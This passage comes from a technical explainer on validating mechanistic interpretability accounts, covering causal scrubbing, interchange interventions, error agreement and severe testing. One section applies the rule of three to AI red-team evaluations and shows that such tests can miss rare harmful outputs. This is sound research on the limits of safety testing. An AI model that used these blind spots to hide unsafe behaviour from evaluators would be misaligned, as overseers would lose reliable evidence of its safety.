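More specific hypotheses score lower because they permit more swaps, often several layers deep, and each swap can expose an error. The most specific hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Errors also accumulate when hypotheses are combined. The hypotheses that scored 88% and 84% fall short of 100% by 12 and 16 points, and the combined one falls short by 28.

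A hypothesis with a lower score therefore isn't necessarily worse. A hypothesis that treats the whole model as one node would score 100% without explaining anything. Scores are most informative when we compare similarly detailed hypotheses, or when a more detailed hypothesis scores almost as high as a less detailed one.

The baseline also makes these scores look better than they are. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, compared with 4.30 for the shuffled baseline. It would score 87%, higher than two of the scores in the table. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hypotheses, because the scrubbed model remains very confident and loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Adjusting its confidence would probably reduce its loss considerably. Still, one of the researchers later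 acknowledged that they should have reported the comparison.

### Revising a hypothesis about induction heads

The second test concerned induction heads in a language model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict it. Where a head attends depends on how well a query from the current position matches a key from each earlier position. The head then passes on a value from the positions it attends to.

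In the usual explanation of induction heads, the query and the value come straight from the tokens at their positions. The key comes from a previous token head in the first layer, which gives each position information about the token before it. The companion post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested these claims separately and together. Scrubbing recovered 90% of performance when testing the claim about values, 79% for keys, and 51% for queries, but only 35% when testing all three together. The researchers then revised the hypothesis four times.

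| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| The usual explanation | 35% |
| All first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys can also draw on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run without any swaps when forming queries and keys | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but when forming queries, three heads act as if they always attended to the current token | 86% |

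These percentages aren't comparable with those for the parenthesis checker because the baseline is different. Here 0% is the loss when the induction heads run on an unrelated text (0.213), and 100% is the intact model's loss (0.160).

The initial 35% is good evidence that the usual explanation leaves out much of what these heads use. The 86% is weaker evidence for the final hypothesis, because the researchers scored every version on the same selection of text and used the scores to decide what to change. They also kept each text paired with the same replacement text across versions. This makes comparisons between versions less noisy, but a revision could score higher just because it suits those particular pairs.

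Most of the revisions also let more information through, which tends to raise the score even if the researchers have misunderstood what the information does. The researchers gave up 5 points to replace the 91% version with a more specific one, so they weren't only maximizing the score. But a fair estimate for the final version would need new text. The existing text also includes only passages ending in tokens that often benefit from induction, so these scores don't measure how the heads behave elsewhere.

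### Scrubbing the indirect object circuit

Variengien, who helped discover the indirect object circuit, later tested it with the method used on the induction heads. For the first version of the hypothesis, Variengien let the MLPs run normally along every path in the circuit and swapped the input to everything else. The circuit preserved 50% of the model's logit difference, compared with 87% in the original test with mean ablation. A second version, which kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, preserved 22%. Results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points.

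Variengien gives two reasons for the drop from 87% to 50%. Replacing activations with those from another prompt does more damage here than replacing them with averages, and scrubbing tests particular paths, whereas the original test only chose which heads to keep. In the original test, the name movers at the end of the sentence could receive information directly from the induction heads, although the account has no such connection. Variengien still considers the circuit one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behavior, but concludes that many other paths matter too. The lower scores therefore count mainly against the claim that the circuit is complete and against the connections the account proposes between the heads.

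### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

Researchers have checked the method on small programs whose workings they already knew. One program adds four digits from left to right, as ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. The researchers wrote a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The correct order had no error, and neither did the one that swaps x₀ and x₁, which produces the same intermediate sums. For the other 22 orders, the error grew with the number of wrong steps. The error should behave this way, but on other programs the method passes hypotheses that are false or uninformative.

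Gains and losses can cancel in the average. Suppose a program adds three digits and a fourth number, which is either 1 or −1, and then adds 2 by mistake. Its error is always 2. To test the false hypothesis that the fourth number doesn't matter, scrubbing replaces that number at random. Half the time the replacement is the same number and the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases −1 replaces 1 and the error falls to 0, and in the remaining quarter 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100% although half the program's answers have changed.

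We would notice this by comparing the program's answers before and after scrubbing on each input. Redwood chose to compare averages because some of a model's variation is noise that a good account needn't reproduce. Comparing averages is reasonable for explaining overall performance, but not for predicting individual answers.

An incomplete hypothesis can also pass when it leaves out both a part that helps and one that hinders, because their effects cancel. Suppose a logit difference of 3.5 consists of 3.5 from the name movers, 1 from an undiscovered head and −1 from the negative name movers. Scrubbing replaces the last two contributions with ones unrelated to the current names, which reduces both to about zero. The scrubbed model still scores 3.5, so the researcher has no reason to look for the missing head. Redwood gives the negative name movers as an example of this problem.

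A partial account of such a head can also be useful. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, on ordinary text as well as on indirect objects. They found that if earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. This mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The rest is unexplained, and the account covers only one head, so it can't establish how the model as a whole chooses a name. But it lets researchers specify in a hypothesis what the head does, which was only speculation in the original account of the circuit.

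Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between hypotheses about features that always occur together in the data. In the original indirect object sentences, the repeated name always belongs to the person doing the giving. The hypotheses that a head signals "the giver" and that it signals "the repeated name" therefore permit the same swaps and get the same score. Distinguishing them would require sentences in which the giver's name is not the repeated one. Even an imperfect correlation can hide a mistake. When the researchers omitted the check on the first parenthesis from their basic hypothesis, it still scored 88%, compared with 93% when they included it. They could not have identified the missing check from the 88% score alone.

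A hypothesis can also score higher because it ignores correlations inside the model. Suppose two parts introduce errors that are always both 1 or both −1. Their sum is 2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If scrubbing picks the two errors from different inputs, they often cancel and the variance falls to 2, which can make the model look better. In the parenthesis checker, the researchers first tested a detailed claim about the depth-checking head's input at each position, and it recovered 77%. When they split that input into pieces and sampled them separately, the score rose to 84%, a gain they did not consider legitimate.

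An unspecific hypothesis can pass because it omits the steps that might be wrong. Suppose a program receives two numbers from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. A hypothesis with the single node "x₀ is greater than x₁" scores perfectly, because the two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers. The hypothesis predicts the output correctly, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the program compares the numbers directly. The difference could matter on new inputs, such as x₀ = 1 and x₁ = −1, where x₀ is greater but 1/x₀ is not less than 1/x₁.

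Finally, the dataset may not contain the inputs that a test needs. Redwood gives the example of a hypothesis about a text with a certain first name at three exact positions and a certain last name at three others. Probably only one text on the web fits that description. The algorithm can then replace an activation only with itself, which changes nothing and so doesn't test the hypothesis. The same problem arises when a feature is continuous, such as a probability, because two inputs rarely have exactly the same value. Redwood has experimented with allowing swaps between similar values but has not settled on how best to define this version.

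### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

Redwood proposes to remedy this by letting an adversary look for permitted swaps that make a hypothesis fail. If the fourth number in the addition program doesn't matter, we should be able to replace it with 1 every time. Doing so raises the average error from 2 to 3, which shows that the hypothesis is wrong. In the example with the undiscovered head, an adversary would leave the negative name movers alone and swap only that head's contribution. The logit difference would fall from 3.5 to 2.5, so the researcher would learn that something important was missing.

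The same approach would remove the improvement from splitting up the depth-checking head's input. Under the hypothesis, the researcher can sample the pieces together or separately, so an adversary could choose to sample them together, and the score would return to 77%.

An adversary can't fix the other problems, because it can use only swaps that the hypothesis permits and the dataset supplies. It can't separate the giver from the repeated name if they are the same person in every sentence, or find a fault in steps that the researcher never described. Searching for the worst swaps in a large model could also take a lot of computation, and the researchers suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false hypothesis. They regard a passing result as an argument that later evidence can overturn.

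### Disagreement over the percentages

When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, it expected the method to become a large part of its interpretability work. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, was less confident in a comment on the post a few months later. Shlegeris wrote that causal scrubbing produced "numbers like 20% and 50%" for the induction and parenthesis hypotheses, and admitted not knowing what they meant. These are lower than the post's figures of 35% to 86% for induction and 72% to 88% for parentheses, and Shlegeris didn't explain the difference in the comment. Shlegeris would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct at 95%, but was unsure whether the existing ones were good enough for safety work or too incomplete to be useful.

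In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the score the most reasonable available measure of how much of a behavior an account explains, but saw the method's main contribution as negative. The results helped persuade Redwood to abandon interpretability research, because Shlegeris had come to believe that nobody could produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toys. Shlegeris thought other researchers had made little use of the method partly because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad.

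Other commenters on the post drew different conclusions. One reported that published accounts of small networks for modular arithmetic had held up well under causal scrubbing and listed other successes on very small models. Another liked the method but worried that it sets too high a standard for a circuit.

These assessments are partly about different models, so both can be right. A complete account may be possible for a small arithmetic network even if it isn't for a language model. But the doubt about the percentages applies to both. Under one baseline, a program that ignores its input scores 87% on the parenthesis task. An 86% score therefore doesn't mean that researchers understand 86% of the mechanism, though percentages can still help rank hypotheses about the same behavior, as they did for induction.

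### Changing the answer on purpose

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that, according to the account, should not change the answer. It tests whether a part is free of other influences more directly than whether the part has the effect the account assigns to it. Interchange interventions test that effect by changing a variable in both the account and the model and checking whether their answers still match.

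*Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a task involving two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one does. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

Y₁ = whether the first pair matches
Y₂ = whether the second pair matches
Z = whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal

Suppose the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". A second input, called the source, is a square and a pentagon followed by two triangles. If we set Y₂ to its value on the source, the algorithm treats both pairs as matching and changes its answer to "true". We then run the neural network on the base input, but give the neurons assigned to Y₂ their activations from the source. If those neurons have the same causal role as Y₂, the network should also change its answer to "true".

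Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these experiments in which the two answers agree. With three possible shapes in four places, the task has 81 inputs. Testing Y₁ or Y₂ alone with every combination of base and source takes 81², or 6,561, experiments, and testing both with separate sources takes 81³, or 531,441. The researchers built the network in their example by hand to carry out this algorithm, and the two answers agreed in every experiment. Researchers can run only a sample of the possible experiments on a language model.

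For the same network, causal scrubbing can accept a false hypothesis that interchange interventions reject. Suppose a researcher claims that the Y₁ neurons and the Y₂ neurons each hold a full copy of all four shapes, and that the output part receives both copies but computes the answer from the first. Causal scrubbing allows either group's activations to be replaced only with those from an identical input, so nothing changes and the hypothesis scores 100%.

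Now we give the Y₁ neurons their activations from the source and run the rest of the network on the base input. According to the hypothesis, these neurons hold the whole source, so the network should give the source's answer, which is "false" because only its second pair matches. But the Y₁ neurons represent only the first pair, so the network combines the source's mismatched first pair with the base's mismatched second pair and answers "true". A hypothesis that overstates the information a part holds can therefore pass causal scrubbing and still fail a test that changes that information.

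According to *Causal Abstraction*, the difference arises because causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to select inputs and never intervenes on it. Under the full definition of causal abstraction, corresponding interventions must have matching effects on all the variables in the account. Interchange intervention accuracy is a weaker test because it compares only the final answers. Causal scrubbing is stricter than an ordinary interchange intervention in one respect, though neither test makes the other unnecessary. Scrubbing computes a part separately for each later part that uses it, so it can send a different version to each, which an ordinary interchange intervention doesn't do.

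Researchers who use interchange interventions also have to decide which parts of the network to match with which variables. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong matches may miss a causal structure that is present. They can search for matches automatically, but if the map between activations and variables is flexible enough, a good score may be due more to the map than to the network.

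### Requiring every step to match

Causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy both test an account by the model's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that the account's intermediate steps should also match the model's. They treat the model and the account as two programs divided into the same number of steps. The model's steps produce activations, while the account's steps produce human-readable symbols, such as "the first pair matches".

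To compare the two, researchers need a translation in each direction. An abstraction function α converts activations into symbols, and a concretization function γ converts symbols back into activations. Palumbo and colleagues state four conditions, which they call axioms. Each must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, where ε is the error rate the researcher will accept.

| Axiom | What must match |
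|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The account's symbols after steps 1 to i, and the network's activations at that point, translated by α |
| Component equivalence | The same, but with only step i of the account, starting from the network's own translated activations |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final output before and after the account replaces steps 1 to i, using γ to convert its symbols back |
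| Component replaceability | The same, but with the account replacing only step i |

An account can meet the conditions on single steps and still fail the ones on longer sequences, because errors can build up. If an account has 10 steps and each is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole could be wrong on as many as 20%. With 50 steps, it could be wrong on every input. Researchers therefore have to run the steps together to measure the total error. Palumbo and colleagues point out that an influential earlier analysis of modular addition tested the steps individually but not in sequence.

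They applied the axioms to that modular addition network and to a small transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause is satisfied if at least one of its two conditions holds. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. According to their account, the first part of the transformer reads the formula into clauses, and the second evaluates it under different assignments (five variables allow only 32). They present evidence that their accounts of both networks satisfy the axioms.

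This approach catches some of the errors that causal scrubbing misses. The axioms compare results on each input, so an account of the addition program that left out the fourth number couldn't pass just because its errors averaged out. Prefix equivalence would also rule out an account with the right output but wrong intermediate steps, unless α compensated for those steps. But the one-node account of the program that compares reciprocals would still pass, since the researcher decides how finely to divide the two programs.

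Meeting the first two axioms also shows only that we can read the right symbols from the activations. The network may contain that information without using it, as with any probe. The two replacement axioms provide the causal evidence, because testing them means putting the account's own results into the network and checking whether the network still gives the same answer. To apply the axioms to a large language model, researchers would need suitable translations for every step and an account that uses discrete symbols throughout. Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as minimum requirements for a valid account and accept that meeting them may not always be enough.

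## Why high average agreement can miss the model's errors

The axioms that Palumbo and colleagues propose allow an account to fail on a small share of inputs. If the model rarely makes errors, an account can therefore fail on every input where the model does and still pass. Suppose 50 of 10,000 prompts lead a model to produce unsafe output. An account that always predicts safe output is wrong on all 50 but still agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts.

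### The rule that is always right

We can judge an agreement figure by comparing it with the score of a rule that requires no knowledge of the model. For indirect object identification (IOI), the obvious rule is to always give the correct name. Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 test prompts, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. The rule therefore agrees with the model on 99.1% of the prompts but explains none of its errors.

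The published 26-head circuit agrees with the model slightly less often, about 98.8% of the time, because it reproduces only a few of the model's errors and misses more of its correct answers than that. If we went by average agreement alone, we would prefer the trivial rule to the circuit.

Vision researchers have a standard correction for this problem. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether people and neural networks misclassify the same images. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ whose mistakes are unrelated will both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

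c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If each is right 90% of the time, this share is 82%. Error consistency measures how far the observed share, c_obs, exceeds it:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means that the two always err together, and 0 means that they do so no more often than chance. For the rule that is always right, p₂ is 1, so c_exp and the observed share both equal p₁, and κ is zero. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds whatever the other observer's accuracy. The circuit's κ is about 0.17, so the circuit captures a little about the model's errors that the trivial rule doesn't. Klein and colleagues also found that estimates of κ are unstable when accuracy is close to perfect, so the 0.17 is rough.

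Error consistency has another weakness when there are more than two possible answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that the metric treats two different wrong answers as agreement. An account can therefore get credit for predicting a different mistake from the model's, even though it hasn't explained the mistake the model made.

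### Separate scores for successes and errors

Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by reporting correct agreement and error agreement separately. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly. The table shows their IOI results with mean ablation outside the circuit. F is faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

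| Circuit | Size | F | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer than that because they usually give the correct name where the model gives the wrong one. This is surprising for the three automated methods, which selected circuits for how well they matched the model's full output distribution, with no reward for correct answers.

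The researchers ran the same comparison on seven other combinations of model and task. One was Docstring, in which a four-layer transformer has to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function. The other six came from a public benchmark and involved multiple-choice science questions or subtraction, in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Many of these circuits also preserved correct answers better than errors, but the size of the gap varied, and a small gap didn't always mean that the circuit matched the model well. Switching from mean ablation to resampling cut the gap for the published Docstring circuit from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. The Docstring circuit found by EAP-IG reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers under mean ablation, so circuits don't inevitably miss errors. Readers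 need the agreement rates for both correct answers and errors to interpret the gap.

### Why the circuits miss errors

Circuits may miss errors partly because errors are too rare to influence the search for a circuit, but rarity can't be the whole explanation. In the IOI work, the model made errors on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find circuits. Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, answered 38.4% of the harder science questions used to find circuits incorrectly. On the test questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma's connections still reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors.

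Zhang and colleagues also tried giving errors half of the total weight when ACDC searched for an IOI circuit. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on the model's errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on its correct answers. On 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, such a circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers.

A second explanation is that models tend to err on close calls, where the top two answers have similar logits and a small disturbance can reverse the choice. If so, circuits should do as badly on close calls that the model gets right. To test this, the researchers paired each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by nearly the same margin. For Llama, the largest of the models, this removed the gap on the harder science questions. At 2% of the connections, agreement was 80.0% on all correct answers but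 46.7% on the matched ones, below the 54.9% on errors. That circuit seems to have trouble with close calls whether or not the model answers correctly.

Matching made much less difference to the published IOI circuit. Under mean ablation, the circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers but 14.8% of the errors. Under resampling, matching reduced the gap from 50.5 to 31.3 points, so close calls explain part of that gap. All the IOI circuits still had a gap after matching, which suggests that they leave out something that matters more when the model is wrong.

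### Restoring what the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues looked for the missing parts by adding attention heads back to the published IOI circuit, each at particular token positions. Their search rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors and penalized those that made the circuit lose too many correct answers or grow much larger. They tested the 63 selected additions, without further changes, on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

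| | Original circuit | With 63 additions |
|---|---|---|
| Error agreement | 14.2% | 75.1% |
| Correct agreement | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Overall agreement | 98.6% | 98.7% |

The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement barely changed. A researcher who looked only at average agreement would have had little reason to prefer the extended circuit.

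The researchers also tested random extensions with a similar structure, in case adding heads of any kind would have helped. These reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name by a fixed amount, chosen to match the extension's correct agreement, reproduced only 20.4%. The gain from the 63 additions is therefore unlikely to come from the circuit's larger size or a general bias towards wrong answers. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell somewhat more, by 0.85 points, which exceeded the half point the researchers had allowed.

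The added heads also help show how some of the errors arise. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, and the text ends "Courtney gave a bone to". The model wrongly prefers "Courtney". The object plays no role in the published account. But when the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object's position with information from a prompt about a snack, the extended circuit preferred the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Most of these corrections (68) disappeared if the S-inhibition heads, which normally turn the name movers away from the repeated name, kept their output from before the replacement. On many of these prompts, then, the object weakens the suppression of the repeated name.

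The original circuit already contained the heads that make this mistake, but ablation had removed the inputs that cause them to make it, so the circuit chose the correct name. When the researchers gave the circuit's name movers the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads, it chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. A second route, through five first-layer heads that change how the model represents the correct name, was enough to reproduce 35 of the errors.

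### Error agreement as a test

Zhang and colleagues consider error agreement a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. Their results show why it isn't sufficient. For Qwen, the smallest of the benchmark models, they took a circuit for the harder science questions and added a fixed amount to the logit of each answer letter. Error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement rose from 59.3% to 70.3%. These corrections may reflect Qwen's preference for certain letters, but they don't identify any part of the network that causes it. Geirhos and colleagues likewise treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

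Whether the test is necessary depends on the claim. An account that is supposed to predict the model on every prompt, or to include everything that matters, has to reproduce the errors, but an account of how the model succeeds may not need to. For example, the account of look-ahead in the chess network supports a claim about what the network can compute, but not predictions of when it will fail.

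### Looking at the worst cases

Sorting prompts by whether the model is right requires a correct answer for each prompt. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), used a test that doesn't need correct answers. It measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's on a million combinations of a prompt and a replacement prompt, then examined the combinations with the largest divergence. It ran this test twice on each of three published circuits, first pairing prompts freely and then using the original pairings, which for IOI kept the same place and object in both prompts.

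| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | Worst, free pairing | Mean, original pairing | Worst, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With the original pairings, the IOI circuit was close to the model on average, but its worst case was more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The prompts on which the circuit did poorly look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model correctly predicts "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". Unlike in the errors that Zhang and colleagues studied, the model is right here and the circuit is wrong. Average agreement also hides such cases if they are rare enough.

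The circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The later experiments with the snack support the broader idea that the object matters, but they don't show that romance plays a role.

Some of the failures under free pairing may come from the test itself. Seven of the ten worst Docstring cases used the same replacement prompt, which had an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to answer "file" as well. Geng and colleagues would call this context distortion. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing by arguing that the IOI account gives places and objects no role, so changing them should do no harm. Free pairing is a fair test of whether the account is complete, but the original pairings are fairer for testing only whether the named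 heads do what the account says.

The Greater-Than circuit gave the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases under free pairing. But all these worst cases come from random samples, and the IOI prompts used only eight objects. A random sample of about 1,000 independent cases can put a fairly tight upper bound on the 99th percentile of the divergence with 95% confidence, but it can't bound the maximum, which may occur in a case outside the sample.

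### What zero failures can show

Suppose an account matches the model on all n prompts tested. If the account fails at a rate p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked.

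*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. The table gives the chance that a test finds no harmful output.

| True rate of harmful output | 520 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
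| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures on 520 prompts is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. The same limit applies to testing a mechanistic account. If a model behaves unsafely on 1 prompt in 100,000, a set of 10,000 prompts has a 90.5% chance of containing no unsafe behavior. In that case, even perfect agreement between the account and the model on the set doesn't show whether the account would predict the unsafe behavior.

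Even when the set contains unsafe behavior, the relevant n is the number of unsafe cases. An account that correctly predicts all 50 unsafe outputs in a set of 10,000 could still miss up to about 6% of unsafe outputs in general (3/50). The much lower bound of 0.03% (3/10,000) applies to its error rate across all prompts.

Two recent methods estimate how often a model fails when failures are too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 sampled responses per model typically contain no failure, which isn't enough to estimate the failure rate. Its method makes failures more common by reversing the effect of fine-tuning on the model's logits, measures the raised rate, and uses it to estimate the original one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate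 how likely each query is to produce a given behavior and extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Neither method tests an explanation of the failures, but both could help researchers find cases on which to test one.

The rule of three also assumes that the prompts are independent, but prompts that share a template usually aren't. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. Suppose a researcher generates 100,000 IOI prompts from 15 templates and ρ is only 0.01. Those prompts are equivalent to roughly 1,500 independent ones, so the bound rises from 0.003% to about 0.2%.

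No correction can extend the bound beyond the distribution the researcher sampled. In Kaur's extreme case, all the harm comes from inputs that the test almost never samples but users almost always give, so the test can find no harm every time even though the deployed model is nearly always harmful. An account tested on templates has the same limitation, and testing it on a million more sentences from those templates would not remove it.

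### Severe tests

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) gives a general explanation of why some successful predictions count for so little. She argues that data support a hypothesis only if it has passed a severe test, meaning that it agrees with the data and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. Mayo takes the idea from Karl Popper and makes it precise using the error rates of statistical tests.

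High agreement on ordinary IOI prompts meets the first condition but not the second. An account can be wrong about everything that causes the model's errors and still score about 99%. The extended circuit matches the model on 75.1% of the model's errors, about five times the original circuit's 14.2%, although the original matches very slightly more of the correct answers. Scoring the few hundred errors separately can therefore reveal a difference between the circuits that barely shows in the average over all 26,000 prompts.

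Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Finding harm in most unsafe models doesn't make a procedure informative if it finds harm in almost as many safe ones. If a procedure finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one attempt that finds nothing lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9. If it instead finds harm in 85% of safe models, five independent attempts that all find nothing lower the odds by a factor of less than 8.

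These factors are likelihood ratios, and Mayo doesn't think they are enough. She criticizes Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who hold that the strength of the evidence depends only on how probable the data are under two competing hypotheses. Mayo argues that it also depends on whether a researcher stated a hypothesis beforehand or built it to fit the data, because someone who is free to build a hypothesis can nearly always find one that fits. Zhang and colleagues chose their 63 additions for reproducing errors on the training prompts, so a good score on those prompts was close to guaranteed. The score on new prompts is a more severe test, since additions that merely suited the training errors would probably have failed it.

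Mayo's other objection is that beating one rival may leave many possibilities untested. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, and so favors the hypothesis that 90% are white by an infinite factor, but it hardly tests whether the figure is 90% or 30%. Similarly, the extended circuit could beat the original and still be wrong about why the model errs. The random extensions and the fixed shift in the output rule out two of the other ways to get a high score. The experiment with the snack tested the proposed cause more directly, because if the object had played no part in the errors, replacing its information would probably have changed few answers.

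## When rival accounts fit the same evidence

An account can pass every test researchers give it even though several rivals would have passed the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extend the term to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. The problem of rival accounts comes up in practice, as in a dispute over how small networks learn group multiplication.

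### Circuits, algorithms and locations

Consider a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. Several subsets of its neurons may each compute XOR on their own, so the circuit may not be unique. The neurons in a single circuit may also fit more than one algorithm, such as these two:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Even if we settle on the first algorithm, several groups of neurons may each behave like its "A OR B" step, so we still would not know where in the network that step happens.

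Méloux and colleagues trained a network of this kind with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of the neurons in each circuit. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, and 45,543 in total. They also started from the two algorithms above and searched for neurons that responded to interchange interventions as the algorithms' steps should. They found 159 placements of the algorithms' steps in the network with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

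Some of these accounts probably differ in trivial ways, since adding a connection with no effect to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. But there was no single simplest account either. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because computing more gates leaves less spare capacity.

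### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

These counts depend on how freely researchers may map activations to the steps of an algorithm. Every interchange intervention needs such a map, and if the map is flexible enough, almost any algorithm passes the test.

Suppose a layer of the XOR network produces a different activation pattern for each of the four inputs. We can then write a lookup table that labels each pattern with the values an algorithm's steps would produce on that input.

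| Input (A, B) | A OR B | NOT (A AND B) | A AND NOT B | B AND NOT A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns of labels fit the first algorithm, and the last two fit the second. To test the first algorithm, we take the input (0, 0) and set "A OR B" to 1, its value on (1, 1). Both labels are now 1, so the algorithm outputs 1. In the table, these labels match the pattern for (0, 1), on which the network also outputs 1. Some interventions produce labels that no input has, such as 0 and 0 for the first algorithm. The map can then use any unused pattern of activations that makes the later layers produce the required answer. Both algorithms pass every test on the same layer.

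The same argument applies beyond XOR whenever a layer keeps every input distinct and the later layers can produce every answer. We can then build a table like this for any algorithm with the right outputs, so passing the test shows only that the layer retains the information and that later layers can turn it into an answer. Researchers usually train their maps instead of writing tables, but a large enough trained map can approximate a table.

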